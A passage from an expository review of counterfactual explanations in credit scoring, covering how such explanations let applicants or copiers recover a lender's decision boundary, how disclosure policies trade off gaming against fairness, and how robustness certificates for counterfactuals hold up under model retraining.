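Even if ρ is secret, a Euclidean counterfactual reveals the relative weights, so the applicant only has to guess where along the step the boundary lies. This reduces the problem to the one-feature example, however many features the model has, so the unlabelled gap must be at least r/κ wide.

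Keeping the gain from lying small can require an impossibly large margin. Take a borrower who earns €20,000, cannot change his income and owes €10,100, just above the €10,000 cutoff. The lender advises a debt of €7,000, which includes a secret margin of €3,000. The borrower considers every cutoff between €7,000 and €10,100 equally likely. Hiding €3,000 of debt would raise his chance of acceptance by 3,000/3,100, or about 97 percentage points. To reduce this to 25 points, the gap between his actual debt and the advised debt would have to be €12,000, so the lender would have to advise a debt of minus €1,900.

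A lender that offers a certificate may reveal the margin, ρ. A guarantee such as "You will still be approved if you miss this target by up to €3,000" is useful to an honest borrower, but if the figure is exact, the borrower also learns ρ. The lender could guarantee a smaller amount than the true margin, and the borrower would then learn only a lower limit on ρ.

If the lender explains acceptances as well as rejections, a borrower can find the boundary with one more question, even if the margin is secret. The borrower takes the advised debt of €7,000, asks what debt would get a person with that debt rejected, and is told €13,000. The boundary is the midpoint, €10,000, whatever the size of the margin, provided it is the same on both sides. Yongjie Wang, Hangwei Qian and Chunyan Miao introduced this kind of attack in 2022, using the counterfactual of a counterfactual to recover a linear classifier.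 According to Otto and colleagues, Wang, Qian and Miao assumed that counterfactuals do not lie exactly on the boundary and showed experimentally that the method works, but did not prove a limit on the number of queries.

Lenders can block this attack by explaining only rejections, which most would probably do anyway, since few people ask why they got a loan. Applicants then have to pool the decisions they received to narrow down the cutoff.

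Drawing a new random margin for each answer makes the lender's cutoff easier to find. Suppose the lender picks each margin uniformly between zero and €3,000, and borrowers who earn €20,000 and can change only their debt compare their letters. The advised debts all lie between €7,000 and €10,000, and the highest is certain to pass. With n letters, the highest advised debt is on average €3,000/(n + 1) below the cutoff, or about €143 with 20 letters. To prevent this, the lender would have to draw the margin once and reuse it, as with the decoy cutoff. Even then, the direction of every Euclidean step would be exact.

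### Models with a curved boundary

In a nonlinear model, one answer reveals only a small piece of the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the step from a rejected person to the closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. If a ball centered on the person grows until it first touches the boundary, the point of contact is the closest counterfactual. The ball touches the boundary there without crossing it, so the two have the same tangent plane. The step is a radius of the ball, so it is at right angles to that plane.

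A known margin doesn't necessarily stop a counterfactual from revealing the boundary. Suppose the lender moves the counterfactual until a ball of radius ρ around it fits inside the accepted region. If the ball touches the boundary at a single point, that point lies on the line from the counterfactual back to the person, at distance ρ from the counterfactual. This argument fails at corners and in narrow regions, where the ball touches the boundary in several places. It also fails if the lender defines the margin by score. If the lender requires a predicted probability of 70%, for example, the step from the person to the counterfactual is at right angles to the 70% surface, which may not be parallel to the boundary at 50%.

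Dissanayake and Dutta also estimate how many counterfactuals a copier would need to reconstruct the boundary. For a smooth, convex accepted region and exact closest counterfactuals, the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong shrinks like n^(−2/(d − 1)), where n is the number of randomly placed counterfactuals and d is the number of features. Doubling n divides the error by four when there are two features, but with 11 features, halving the error takes 32 times as many counterfactuals. The lender gets this protection from the number of features and the curvature of the boundary, without adding any margin.

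For neural networks built from ReLU units, which have boundaries made up of flat pieces, they divide the input space into small cells. They assume that the boundary is flat within each cell, so one closest counterfactual per cell is enough. If the boundary passes through k cells, and a random query has a probability of at least v of producing a counterfactual in any given one of them, then n queries recover every piece with a probability of at least

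1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ.

With k = 100 and v = 0.01, this takes 757 queries for 95% confidence. These values are made up, and Dissanayake and Dutta note that they have no exact way to determine them for a real network. For a linear model that explains only rejections, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of the input space that the model rejects. If v is 30%, ten random queries succeed 97% of the time, because a single rejection is enough.

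### Copying real models

The experiments use a less exact approach, in which the attacker trains a copy on the answers. Researchers measure success by fidelity, the share of inputs to which the copy and the original give the same label. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They trace the use of counterfactuals to train copies to Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs, who in 2020 treated people's profiles and their counterfactuals alike as ordinary labelled examples. Their copies reached a fidelity of about 93% with 1,000 queries on Adult, a set of US census records, when the attacker knew how each feature was distributed.

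This number is hard to interpret without a comparison. About 76% of the people in the Adult data are in the lower income class, so unless the test set was balanced, a copy that always predicted a low income would have agreed with a good model about three quarters of the time. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right comparison is the same attacker without the explanations, and that many studies change other things at the same time. One of the clearer comparisons in their review is for gradients rather than counterfactuals. An image classifier needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

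Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples also misplaces the copy's boundary. Training tends to put it about halfway between the accepted and rejected examples. If the accepted examples are mostly counterfactuals right at the true boundary, the copy accepts people whom the original rejects. Dissanayake and Dutta correct for this by changing the training penalty for counterfactuals, so that it applies only if the copy gives one a probability of acceptance below 50%. They therefore don't need counterfactuals from both sides of the boundary, or exact knowledge of how far past it each one lies.

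With 400 queries and a copy of the same architecture, this raised average fidelity on test data from 91% to 94% on Adult and from 89% to 99% on a set of credit card defaults. They then tried other kinds of counterfactual on HELOC, a data set about home equity credit lines, including robust ones from a method called ROAR. The average fidelity of their copies on test data was:

| Counterfactuals released | 100 queries | 200 queries |
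|---|---|---|
| Closest (Euclidean) | 95% | 96% |
| Nearest real accepted profile | 95% | 96% |
| Robust (ROAR) | 92% | 95% |
| Generated to look realistic (C-CHVAE) | 80% | 82% |

Robust counterfactuals lowered the copier's score by three percentage points at 100 queries and one at 200. On inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space, they lowered it by eight points and then three. Even in a nonlinear model, and with a training method that doesn't need the margins as input, the protection was small and shrank with more queries. The C-CHVAE counterfactuals hindered copying much more, although they were not designed to be robust. These results come from one data set, and the published averages for this comparison have no measure of spread, so a one-point difference may be due to chance. Without a copy trained on labels alone for comparison, it is also unclear how much any of the counterfactuals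 contributed to the copying.

Fidelity is also the wrong measure for a lender worried about gaming. Suppose 10% of applicants are close enough to the boundary for a lie to work, and a copy has 95% fidelity. A copy's mistakes tend to be near the boundary, so it could mislabel up to half of those applicants. But a copy with only 80% fidelity could be exactly right about the stretch of boundary that matters to a particular applicant. Dissanayake and Dutta did not measure how useful their copies would be to an applicant deciding whether to lie. Yan and Zhang excluded counterfactuals, so they did not estimate boundary certainty for robust ones.

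## Is hiding the boundary the right aim?

Yan and Zhang want the lender's decisions to stay the same whether or not it explains them. That is a sensible aim if the model judges honest applicants correctly and every change people make is a lie. Other researchers drop one or both of these assumptions and recommend revealing part of the rule, or even advising people on how to pass.

These positions diverge in the case of two applicants with nearly identical finances. Both earn €20,000, and people with that income are worth lending to if they owe no more than €12,000. The woman owes €11,900, so she is worth lending to, but the man owes €12,100 and is not. The lender expects people to understate their debts, so it accepts only those who report €10,000 or less. Taking €1,000 off the reported debt, by hiding it or paying it off, costs an applicant a third of what the loan is worth to them, so neither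 would take off more than €3,000.

If margin-distancing works as intended, the man and the woman both report their real debts and the lender rejects both. Rejecting the man is correct, but rejecting the woman is a mistake that remains because the method preserves all the model's decisions on honest reports. A lender that moved its cutoff to €12,000 and kept everyone honest would judge both correctly, but Yan and Zhang treat the model as fixed.

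### Telling people part of the truth

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* also treats every change as a lie that doesn't affect a person's true qualification. But its goal is for as many decisions as possible to match people's true qualifications after they have responded. The lender may announce any set of possible rules that includes the real one. Applicants update their shared prior as they do in Yan and Zhang's model, then report whatever maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

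Suppose applicants initially put a probability of 1/2 on a cutoff of €10,000, and 1/4 each on cutoffs of €4,000 and €3,000. The two stricter cutoffs are out of reach for anyone who owes more than €10,000. Such a person will report €10,000 if

(debt − 10,000) / 3,000 < probability that the cutoff is €10,000.

| What the lender announces | Probability of a €10,000 cutoff | Who gets a loan | Mistakes |
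|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Debts below €11,500 | Rejects good borrowers from €11,500 to €12,000 |
| "It isn't €3,000" | 2/3 | Debts below €12,000 | None |
| "It's €10,000" | 1 | Debts below €13,000 | Accepts bad borrowers from €12,000 to €13,000 |

Hiding €1,900 costs the woman 63% of the loan's value, and hiding €2,100 costs the man 70%, so a two-thirds chance of getting the loan is enough to make her hide the debt, but not enough for him. But the partial announcement also leads people who owe between €4,000 and €5,000 to hide some of their debt in case the cutoff is €4,000, although the lender would have accepted them anyway.

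With a uniform prior over a continuous range, the best announcement has a simple form. Let applicants consider every cutoff from €4,000 to €16,000 equally likely. If the lender leaves them with a range at least €3,000 wide, hiding another euro never adds more to their chances than it costs, so nobody lies. That is the outcome margin-distancing aims for, and here it means rejecting every good borrower who owes more than €10,000. If the range is narrower, everyone within €3,000 of its strict end reports exactly that figure, which is sure to pass. The lender can therefore announce that the cutoff is somewhere between €9,000 and €11,000, and everyone who owes less than €12,000 will pass, but nobody who owes more. (The published theorem adds a condition on the lenient end of the range that is impossible to meet with such a wide prior. A range narrower than €3,000 is enough.)

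A lender that can change its cutoff doesn't need this vagueness. It could set the cutoff at €9,000 and publish it, and the same people would pass. But the woman would then have to hide €2,900, whereas €1,900 was enough under the "it isn't €3,000" announcement.

Sometimes the decision-maker has no stricter cutoff available. In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people above 1.9 are qualified, and the cutoff is 2. Raising a score by one point costs as much as acceptance is worth. If people know the cutoff, everyone above 1 reports a 2, and only 55% of decisions are correct. If they instead believe the cutoff is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, every decision is correct. But accuracy leaves out the cost to unqualified people. Those between 0.9 and 1.8, 45% of the population, raise their scores to 1.8, and the decision-maker rejects them all.

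The best amount to reveal also depends on which mistakes matter. The paper proves that, for any fixed cutoff at least as strict as the true threshold, full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections. Disclosing nothing produces no more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure, but partial disclosure may produce fewer than either. An advocate for rejected borrowers and a lender worried about bad loans could therefore accept the whole model and still disagree about what to publish.

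Computing the best announcement can be hard even with one feature. In the first example, the lender had to leave in stricter rules whose prior probabilities added up to exactly 1/4. When there are many such rules with unequal probabilities, choosing which ones to leave in is the subset-sum problem. Finding the best announcement is therefore NP-hard for arbitrary priors, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For a uniform prior over n possible cutoffs, an algorithm finds it in about n³ steps.

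The applicants may have a harder problem than the lender. Someone facing n possible rules must choose which of 2ⁿ combinations to satisfy. The paper proves that no method can avoid an exponential search in general, even with two features. For linear rules, the number of regions to check grows only like n^d, where d is the number of features, so the search is manageable when d is small. Real borrowers presumably don't search this way, so the precise announcements above depend on people calculating better than they are likely to.

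### Advice that makes people better borrowers

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, make the opposite assumption about what a change means. In their model, someone who moves to a new profile becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it. The lender then has a reason to help people change, and it chooses explanations to maximise

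utility = average of π(x) × (P(repay | x) − γ).

Here π(x) is the probability that the lender accepts profile x, γ is the repayment probability at which the lender breaks even, and the average is over the profiles people have after responding.

The lender picks at most k accepted profiles and shows each rejected person one of them. People don't know the policy or see what others receive. They adopt the profile if acceptance is worth at least the cost of getting there, and otherwise change nothing. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez include the limit k to protect trade secrets, since an outsider could otherwise pose as many different people and collect the whole policy. (The profiles are not the closest counterfactuals, so the direction of the advice does not give away a linear boundary as it did earlier.)

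Suppose the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Someone who owes €12,000 has that chance, and every €1,000 less debt adds three percentage points. The woman is willing to reduce her debt to as little as €8,900, and the man to €9,100. If the lender can offer only one profile, €9,100 is the best choice. Both applicants would adopt it and end up 8.7 points above break-even, for a total of 17.4. Offering only €8,900 would give 9.3, since the man wouldn't adopt it. Offering both profiles would give 18.0.

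The €8,900 profile therefore adds 9.3 points on its own but only 0.6 once the lender already offers €9,100. This diminishing return is called submodularity. Finding the best set of k profiles is NP-hard, but a greedy method can keep adding whichever profile raises utility most. Submodularity guarantees that this method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. If the lender chooses its decision policy at the same time, the problem is still NP-hard, but a randomised algorithm gives an approximation guarantee. In experiments on lending and credit card data, these methods gave the decision-maker higher utility than the alternatives tested.

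The applicants do less well. If the lender offers both profiles, it directs the woman to a debt of €8,900, and getting there uses up the loan's entire value to her. A debt of €10,000 would also have got her the loan and left her with 37% of its value. For the lender, the lower debt raises the probability of repayment by 3.3 percentage points. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend such advice on the grounds that she would be willing to follow either recommendation, and that the more demanding one is likely to leave her better off in the long run. That could be true of debt, but the utility formula doesn't ensure it.

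A NeurIPS reviewer of *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) raised this objection, calling the model "inherently extractive" because a lender could make someone bear a cost of 0.5 to raise its own utility by 0.01. The reviewer also asked whether anyone ends up worse off than if the lender had ignored people's responses. A borrower can end up worse off if the lender also controls the policy, because it may reject her when it could already accept her at a profit, to push her to pay off more debt first.

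### Advice that does not backfire

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* starts from the minimum standard that no explanation should lead applicants to make a change that leaves them worse off than doing nothing. Many common explanations don't meet it. In one example, an insurer calculates a customer's risk score as x², and her x is 5, so her score is 25. The insurer explains the model with a straight line that matches it at that point and falls by 10 for every unit she takes off x. Lowering x to 2 would cost her 27, which seems worthwhile because, according to the line, her score would improve by 30. Her real score falls only from 25 to 4, an improvement of 21, so she ends up worse off by 6.

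An approximation is safe for people whatever their costs only if it never predicts a bigger improvement than the model gives. In a simulation with 100 people, approximations based on a curve fitted at each person's position led 49% to make themselves worse off, and the explanation method LIME led 95% to do so.

The alternative is to recommend a specific new profile and state the prediction the model would give it, as counterfactual explanations do. Remark 3.3 in the paper notes that such a recommendation never leads to a harmful response, however the lender chooses it, and in the simulation even random recommendations harmed nobody. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions. People know their own costs and the two predictions, and they choose the recommended profile only if it is better for them than their current one. They are assumed not to use the recommendation to guess at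 a cheaper profile, as the borrowers in the previous section did. The result also assumes that the promised prediction still holds when they come back.

Theorem 3.6 goes further, showing that for any explanation method that leads people only to non-harmful responses, there is a method that gives only recommendations and leads to exactly the same responses. The lender can simply recommend to each person what they would have done under the original method. This requires that people with the same recorded features who receive the same explanation respond identically. If three borrowers look alike to the lender but differ in how hard they find it to pay off debt, an approximate model might lead them to three different targets, while with a single recommendation they can only follow it or stay as they are. The paper suggests that the decision-maker could ask people about their preferences first,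 or offer several recommendations.

The theorem concerns what people do, and an explanation can satisfy it without explaining much. If margin-distancing works perfectly and nobody changes anything, the lender can get the same behaviour by recommending that everyone stay as they are. The paper explicitly sets aside whether explanations help people understand the model, but that understanding is Yan and Zhang's reason for publishing examples.

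It does give some evidence that a lender can benefit from choosing its recommendations well. On the German credit data, training the model and the recommendations together gave an F₁ score (a measure that combines missed and mistaken acceptances) of 0.90 after people had responded, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed ways of generating counterfactuals. In the simulation, 84% of people followed the optimised advice, while everyone followed the fixed kind. The study did not test this with real applicants.

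### Which policy serves whom

For the two borrowers, the effect of each policy depends on whether they hide debt or pay it off:

| What the lender offers | If they hide debt | If they pay it off |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-distancing that deters all changes | Wrongly rejects her, rightly rejects him | Rejects both, and neither improves |
| Partial release ("it isn't €3,000") | Accepts her, rejects him | Accepts her; he stays rejected, though he could have become a good borrower |
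| Advice to report €10,000 | Accepts both, including a bad borrower | Accepts two good borrowers |
| Advice to report €9,100 | Accepts both, including a bad borrower | Accepts two even better borrowers, who pay more to get there |

If people hide debt, partial release is the only policy here that leads to the correct decision on both the man and the woman. If they pay it off, the same policy keeps the man from getting a loan even though repaying €2,100 would have made him a safer borrower than the woman is now. So the case for keeping him uncertain depends on whether a lower reported debt makes him more likely to repay.

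The last two rows differ in whose welfare counts. At €10,000, the woman keeps 37% of the loan's value after her costs and the man keeps 30%. At €9,100, she keeps 7% and he keeps nothing, while the lender gains 2.7 percentage points in each one's probability of repayment if the change is real. Both recommendations pass the no-harm test, but that test only compares following the advice with doing nothing, so somebody still has to decide how to divide the benefit.

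Causality explains only part of the disagreement. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* assumes, as Yan and Zhang do, that people only pretend to change. It would still have the lender help the woman lie, because she deserves the loan and the cutoff wrongly denies it to her.

### If applicants don't know what causes repayment

Yan and Zhang anticipate the objection that some changes are improvements. They reply in an appendix that the organisation first shows people how its model predicts, and that people do not know the underlying causal model at that stage. They therefore count misreporting in response to the explanation as gaming.

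Without causal knowledge, treating all changes as gaming is the more cautious assumption for a lender. A borrower who knows only what raises her score will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have nothing to do with repaying a loan. For example, she could open new credit cards so that she uses a smaller share of her available credit. This isn't lying, but it doesn't make her more creditworthy. Podimata distinguishes such proxy features from causal ones, which do change a person's true qualification. The lender may not know which is which either. Podimata reports a 2020 result by Miller and colleagues that designing rules to reward improvement and discourage gaming is as hard as working out the causal model. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge this difficulty but assume it away for simplicity.

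But an action's effect doesn't depend on whether the person understands it. If the woman pays off €1,900 to impress the lender, she owes €1,900 less, even if she doesn't know why lenders care. Not knowing makes her less likely to choose a useful change, which is a reason to tell her which changes are useful. If "misreporting" covers only false statements, the reply is true by definition, but it leaves out the borrower who really pays, and the filter affects her too.

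How cautious a lender should be then depends on how many people lie and how much each lie costs. Suppose a lender tells borrowers whose debts are spread evenly between €12,000 and €13,000 that the cutoff is €10,000. Those who pay down to the cutoff end up 6 points above break-even. Those who hide the debt are on average only 1.5 points below break-even, because people just over the cutoff are only slightly worse risks than people just under it. With these made-up figures, the lender gains from telling them unless at least 80% lie. The share of liars should be much lower if the lender can check debts against bank records. Yan and Zhang's caution is easier to justify for features that the lender cannot check, or that people can change without becoming better borrowers.

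## How far past the boundary must a counterfactual lie to stay valid?

A robust counterfactual stays valid when the model or the applicant's input changes. For a linear model, a lender that can bound either kind of change can calculate exactly how far past the boundary the counterfactual must lie. For neural networks, several methods can certify that a counterfactual is robust, but each certificate covers only the kinds of change assumed in its proof.

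### The exact answer for a linear model

Suppose the model accepts an input x if its margin score w·x + b is zero or more, and the lender recommends the counterfactual x′. When the lender retrains, the weights change by a vector u of length at most δ, and the constant b changes by at most δ_b. The score at x′ then changes by u·x′ plus the change in b. The product u·x′ is lowest when u points directly away from x′, where it equals −δ‖x′‖. So x′ keeps its label under every permitted change exactly when

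w·x′ + b ≥ δ‖x′‖ + δ_b.

A person's own error works the same way, with weights and features swapped. If she ends up at x′ + e instead of x′, and e has length at most ε, her score changes by w·e, which is −ε‖w‖ at worst. She passes whatever the direction of her error exactly when

w·x′ + b ≥ ε‖w‖.

Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that this only requires x′ to be at least ε from the boundary.

A hard limit on the error may be unrealistic. If the error in each feature is instead independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then w·e is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The chance of success is

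Φ((w·x′ + b) / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x′ = (2, 2), the score is 6 + 8 − 10 = 4. Since ‖w‖ = 5, x′ is 4/5 = 0.8 from the boundary. The length of x′ is about 2.83.

| What may go wrong | Score needed | Is a score of 4 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights move by up to 1, constant by up to 0.5 | 3.33 | Yes |
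| Weights move by up to 1.5, constant by up to 0.5 | 4.74 | No |
| Person misses by up to 0.8 | 4.00 | Only just |
| Normal error with σ = 0.5 | – | With a probability of 94.5% |

In the second row, the worst change moves the weights to about (1.94, 2.94) and the constant to −10.5, which gives a score of −0.74. The last row assumes people overshoot as often as they fall short. If errors of the same size always count against the applicant, her chance drops to 89%.

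When the model can change and the person can also miss the counterfactual x′, a score of δ‖x′‖ + δ_b + ε(‖w‖ + δ) at x′ is always enough. Here δ and δ_b bound the changes to the weights w and the bias, and ε bounds the person's error. The formula includes δε because the person's error is multiplied by the new weights, which may be larger than the old ones. This score is usually a little higher than necessary, since the worst change to the weights and the worst personal error rarely reinforce each other fully.

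A lender can keep x′ valid with a large enough margin if δ is less than ‖w‖, because each unit that x′ moves directly away from the boundary raises its score by ‖w‖, while the score needed rises by at most δ. If δ is at least ‖w‖, the permitted changes include one that cancels all the weights. Everyone's score then equals the constant, and if that is negative, no target stays valid, however large the margin.

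The answer also depends on how the lender measures the features. If it measures both from 1 instead of 0, x′ becomes (1, 1) and the constant becomes −3, but every score stays the same. The length of x′ falls to 1.41, so with δ = 1.5 and δ_b = 0.5 the score needed is 2.62, and advice that failed in the table passes. This happens because the same limits on the weights and the constant now permit a different set of new models. A lender therefore has to check how far its own weights and constant have moved in past updates, on the feature scales it uses, rather than pick a δ that sounds cautious.

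### Why a high score is not enough for a neural network

In a linear model, a counterfactual's score and the model's weights directly determine how much error it can tolerate before its predicted class changes. That tolerance is harder to calculate for a network with many layers, because small changes in each layer can compound into a large change in the output.

A network with a single input might multiply it by 2 in each of ten successive layers, then subtract 500 and divide by 100. An input of 1 gets a score of (1,024 − 500)/100 = 5.24, which the logistic function converts to a 99.5% probability of acceptance. If retraining lowers each weight from 2 to 1.8, the score falls to −1.43 and the network rejects the same input.

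The linear model 10.24x − 5 gives every input the same score as this network does. If retraining lowers its one weight by the same 10%, an input of 1 still scores 4.2 and passes. Two models can therefore give every input the same score and distance to the boundary, yet a counterfactual may remain valid after an update to only one of them. A rule such as "recommend only targets with a predicted probability above 95%" may work well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a target will stay valid unless the lender also knows something about how the model will change.

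Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that guaranteeing a counterfactual's validity requires some knowledge of how the model may change. For any counterfactual x′, someone could design a new model that copies the old one everywhere except in a tiny region around x′, where it rejects the input. A lender is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a certificate still has to exclude it by stating which model changes it covers.

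### Checking every change up to a given size

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, extend the worst-case calculation for linear models to neural networks. They replace each weight and constant θ with the interval from θ − δ to θ + δ, and compute the lowest score that any network within these intervals could give x′. If that score is zero or more, every such network accepts x′.

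In a linear model, every parameter can move against the applicant at once, so the score must be at least δ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ| + 1), where the 1 accounts for the constant. At x′ = (2, 2) this is 5δ, so a score of 4 is enough for any δ up to 0.8. One of the paper's examples uses the score −x₁ + x₂, with no constant and δ = 0.1. The counterfactual (0.7, 0.7) scores 0, but a permitted change could lower that to −0.14, so it fails. At (0.7, 0.86) the score is 0.16 and the worst change subtracts 0.156, so the counterfactual just passes.

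The problem is harder for a neural network because changing the weights can switch hidden units on or off. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Jiang and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit, and give it to a standard solver.

Their method RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations) applies this test to the profiles in the lender's training data and returns the passing profile closest to the applicant. Optionally, it then tries points on the line from that profile back towards her, in steps of 5% of the way, and returns the closest one that still passes. If at least one training profile passes, RNCE always returns a point, and that point is certain to keep its label under every change in the set. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual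 Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) uses the same worst-case score during the search, instead of testing finished candidates one after another.

If δ limits the largest change in any single parameter, the intervals contain exactly the permitted networks. If δ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, as in the linear formula above, the intervals also contain networks further away than δ allows. The test then sometimes rejects a safe target, but it never approves an unsafe one.

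*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted change to a network's weights would flip the label. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose decision can be flipped by a permitted choice of weights exactly when the formula can be true. A fast method for checking counterfactuals would therefore also solve a famously hard problem in logic. Checking with certainty is still manageable for modest networks, but it can take a long time for complex models, large data sets and large values of δ.

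The lender also has to choose δ. If it only fine-tunes the model on a little new data, it can measure how far the parameters moved in past updates. If it retrains from scratch, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no realistic limit on how far they can move. Swapping two hidden units leaves every prediction unchanged but can move the weights a long way, and a new random start can easily have a similar effect. They suggest raising δ until every counterfactual in a validation set survives several retrained models, ten in their experiments. This is a sensible way to set a safety margin, but the evidence that counterfactuals survive retraining then comes from those ten models, because the proof covers only models whose parameters stay within the intervals.

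### Checking a random sample of changes

Marzari and colleagues trade certainty for speed. Their algorithm, APΔS, draws n networks at random from the same intervals and checks whether all of them accept x′.

Suppose that more than 0.5% of the networks in the intervals reject x′. Then a randomly drawn network accepts x′ with probability below 99.5%, and n draws all accept it with probability below 0.995ⁿ. For n = 1,378 this is about 0.001. If all 1,378 networks accept x′, the lender can say with 99.9% confidence that x′ keeps its label under at least 99.5% of the permitted changes. (The paper misprints the remaining share, 0.005, as 0.05.) The algorithm only has to run the networks, so it works for architectures that a mixed-integer program can't describe.

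APΔS can also search for the largest δ at which a counterfactual stays valid. It starts at 0.0001 and doubles δ until x′ fails on one of the sampled networks, then narrows the range by binary search. The paper claims the same confidence for this search as for a single test, which is too high. A search that ends at a δ of around 0.1 runs about 22 tests, each with up to a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a value, so the risk of at least one such error could be as high as 2.2%. Using about 2,000 draws per test instead of 1,378 would bring that limit back to 0.1%.

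A more serious limitation is that retraining does not change weights at random. In a random draw, increases and decreases mostly cancel. Take a linear model with 100 features, all equal to 1 at x′, whose weights can each move by up to 0.1. To stay valid in the worst case, x′ needs a score of 10. To stay valid under 99.5% of random changes, it needs only about 1.5, and a score of 1.9 gives it an even chance of staying valid in all 1,378 draws. But if new data lead the lender to lower every weight by 0.02, the score falls by 2, and x′ becomes invalid at either of the last two scores. That change is well within the intervals, yet random sampling would almost never produce one like it. A downturn that makes a lender trust all the usual signs of creditworthiness a little less might produce such a change.

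Real updates can also go outside the intervals. Marzari and colleagues trained networks on half of each of four data sets, then added the other half and retrained them. On one set of credit records, the largest parameter change was 1.28, while the certificates they were comparing covered changes of up to 0.05. The certified counterfactuals still kept their labels, but the certificates did not guarantee this for such a large change.

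### Changes that leave most predictions alone

Hamman and colleagues avoid limiting the weights, since a network's weights can change a great deal without much effect on its decisions. They limit the predictions instead. In their model, the lender's next network is random, and they call the change "naturally occurring" if it meets three conditions:

- At every input, the new network's prediction is on average equal to the old one.
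- For realistic inputs, the new prediction varies little around that average.
- No network is too steep, meaning that its predictions at two inputs differ by at most γ times the distance between them (γ is called a Lipschitz constant).

The first two conditions alone give a guarantee. Suppose the current model gives x′ an 80% probability, and the predictions of retrained models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points there. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that the new prediction falls below 50% is at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. But the lender has to know the standard deviation at x′, and the definition ensures a small one only for realistic inputs, so a target in an unusual region can be unsafe even if its predicted probability is high.

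The measure that Hamman and colleagues propose, Stability, therefore looks at the surroundings of x′ as well. It draws k random points x₁, …, x_k from a normal distribution centred on x′ and computes

Stability = the average of m(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖,

where m(xᵢ) is the predicted probability at xᵢ. Each term is the lowest prediction at x′ that would be consistent with the prediction at that neighbour. Their main theorem shows that a counterfactual with sufficiently high Stability keeps its label with high probability after a naturally occurring change. The proof relies on the fact that, for a function that isn't too steep, an average over many normally distributed points stays close to its expected value.

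The deduction for distance can be large when there are many features. Suppose the neighbours have an average prediction of 0.88, γ is 2, and each feature varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. With two features, the average distance to a neighbour is about 0.06, and Stability is about 0.75. With 20 features, the average distance is 0.22 and Stability drops to 0.44, even though the average prediction is still 0.88.

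Since γ is often unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace the deduction with the actual difference between the predictions at x′ and at the neighbour. That difference is never larger than γ times the distance, so the practical version of the measure is never lower than the original. A counterfactual can therefore pass the practical test but fail the one in the theorem.

The condition that the average prediction stays the same is the hardest to accept. It fits a lender that retrains on similar data with a different random seed, but not one that retrains after a wave of defaults and becomes stricter with everybody, which is when borrowers most need protection.

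Marzari and colleagues show that a certificate for naturally occurring changes does not in general cover small changes to the weights, or the other way round. If a network contains a threshold higher than any value in the data, raising it by any amount makes no difference to any real applicant. Such changes are naturally occurring, but no fixed δ covers them all. In the other direction, they construct a small network with an output of 0.52 at x′ and vary each weight at random by up to 0.3. This lowers the average output by about 0.0001, so the changes don't count as naturally occurring. (The paper states that the average is higher, but the proof still holds.) The gap can be much larger in trained networks. On three data sets, random changes of up to 0.3 moved the output at counterfactuals by 0.09 to 0.21 on average.

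### Using retrained models as the sample

None of these certificates applies when a lender trains a new network from scratch on new data. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that APΔS counterfactuals on a breast cancer data set survived 94% of bounded changes to the parameters but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. They point out that this is consistent with the certificate, which doesn't cover retraining.

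*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) presents BetaRCE, a method that lets the lender choose which future models to cover. These can include networks with a different random seed, a different architecture or resampled training data. According to Kostrzewa and Zięba, the lender trains a sample of these models and uses it to estimate a lower bound on the probability that a counterfactual stays valid. BetaRCE starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches outwards until it finds a nearby point whose bound is high enough.

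Kostrzewa and Zięba gave BetaRCE 32 retrained models. Suppose the lender initially considers every survival rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If all 32 models accept x′, a standard Bayesian calculation lets the lender be 95% sure that the survival rate in the family is at least 91%. If one model rejects x′, this lower bound drops to 86%. To be equally sure that the rate is at least 99%, the lender would need about 300 models, all accepting x′.

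These numbers apply to a target the lender chose before looking at the sample. If the search tries many candidates on the same 32 models, the one it stops at may suit those models by luck, and its real survival rate is probably lower than the measured one. The lender could check the final choice on a fresh set of models.

This seems the most useful of the certificates for a lender that retrains regularly, because the sample can include the kind of update the lender carries out. But a family has to come from something the lender already has. Resampling last year's records shows how much the model depends on chance variation in those records, but it can't show what next year's borrowers will be like.

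### Limiting how far an update moves a Bayesian model

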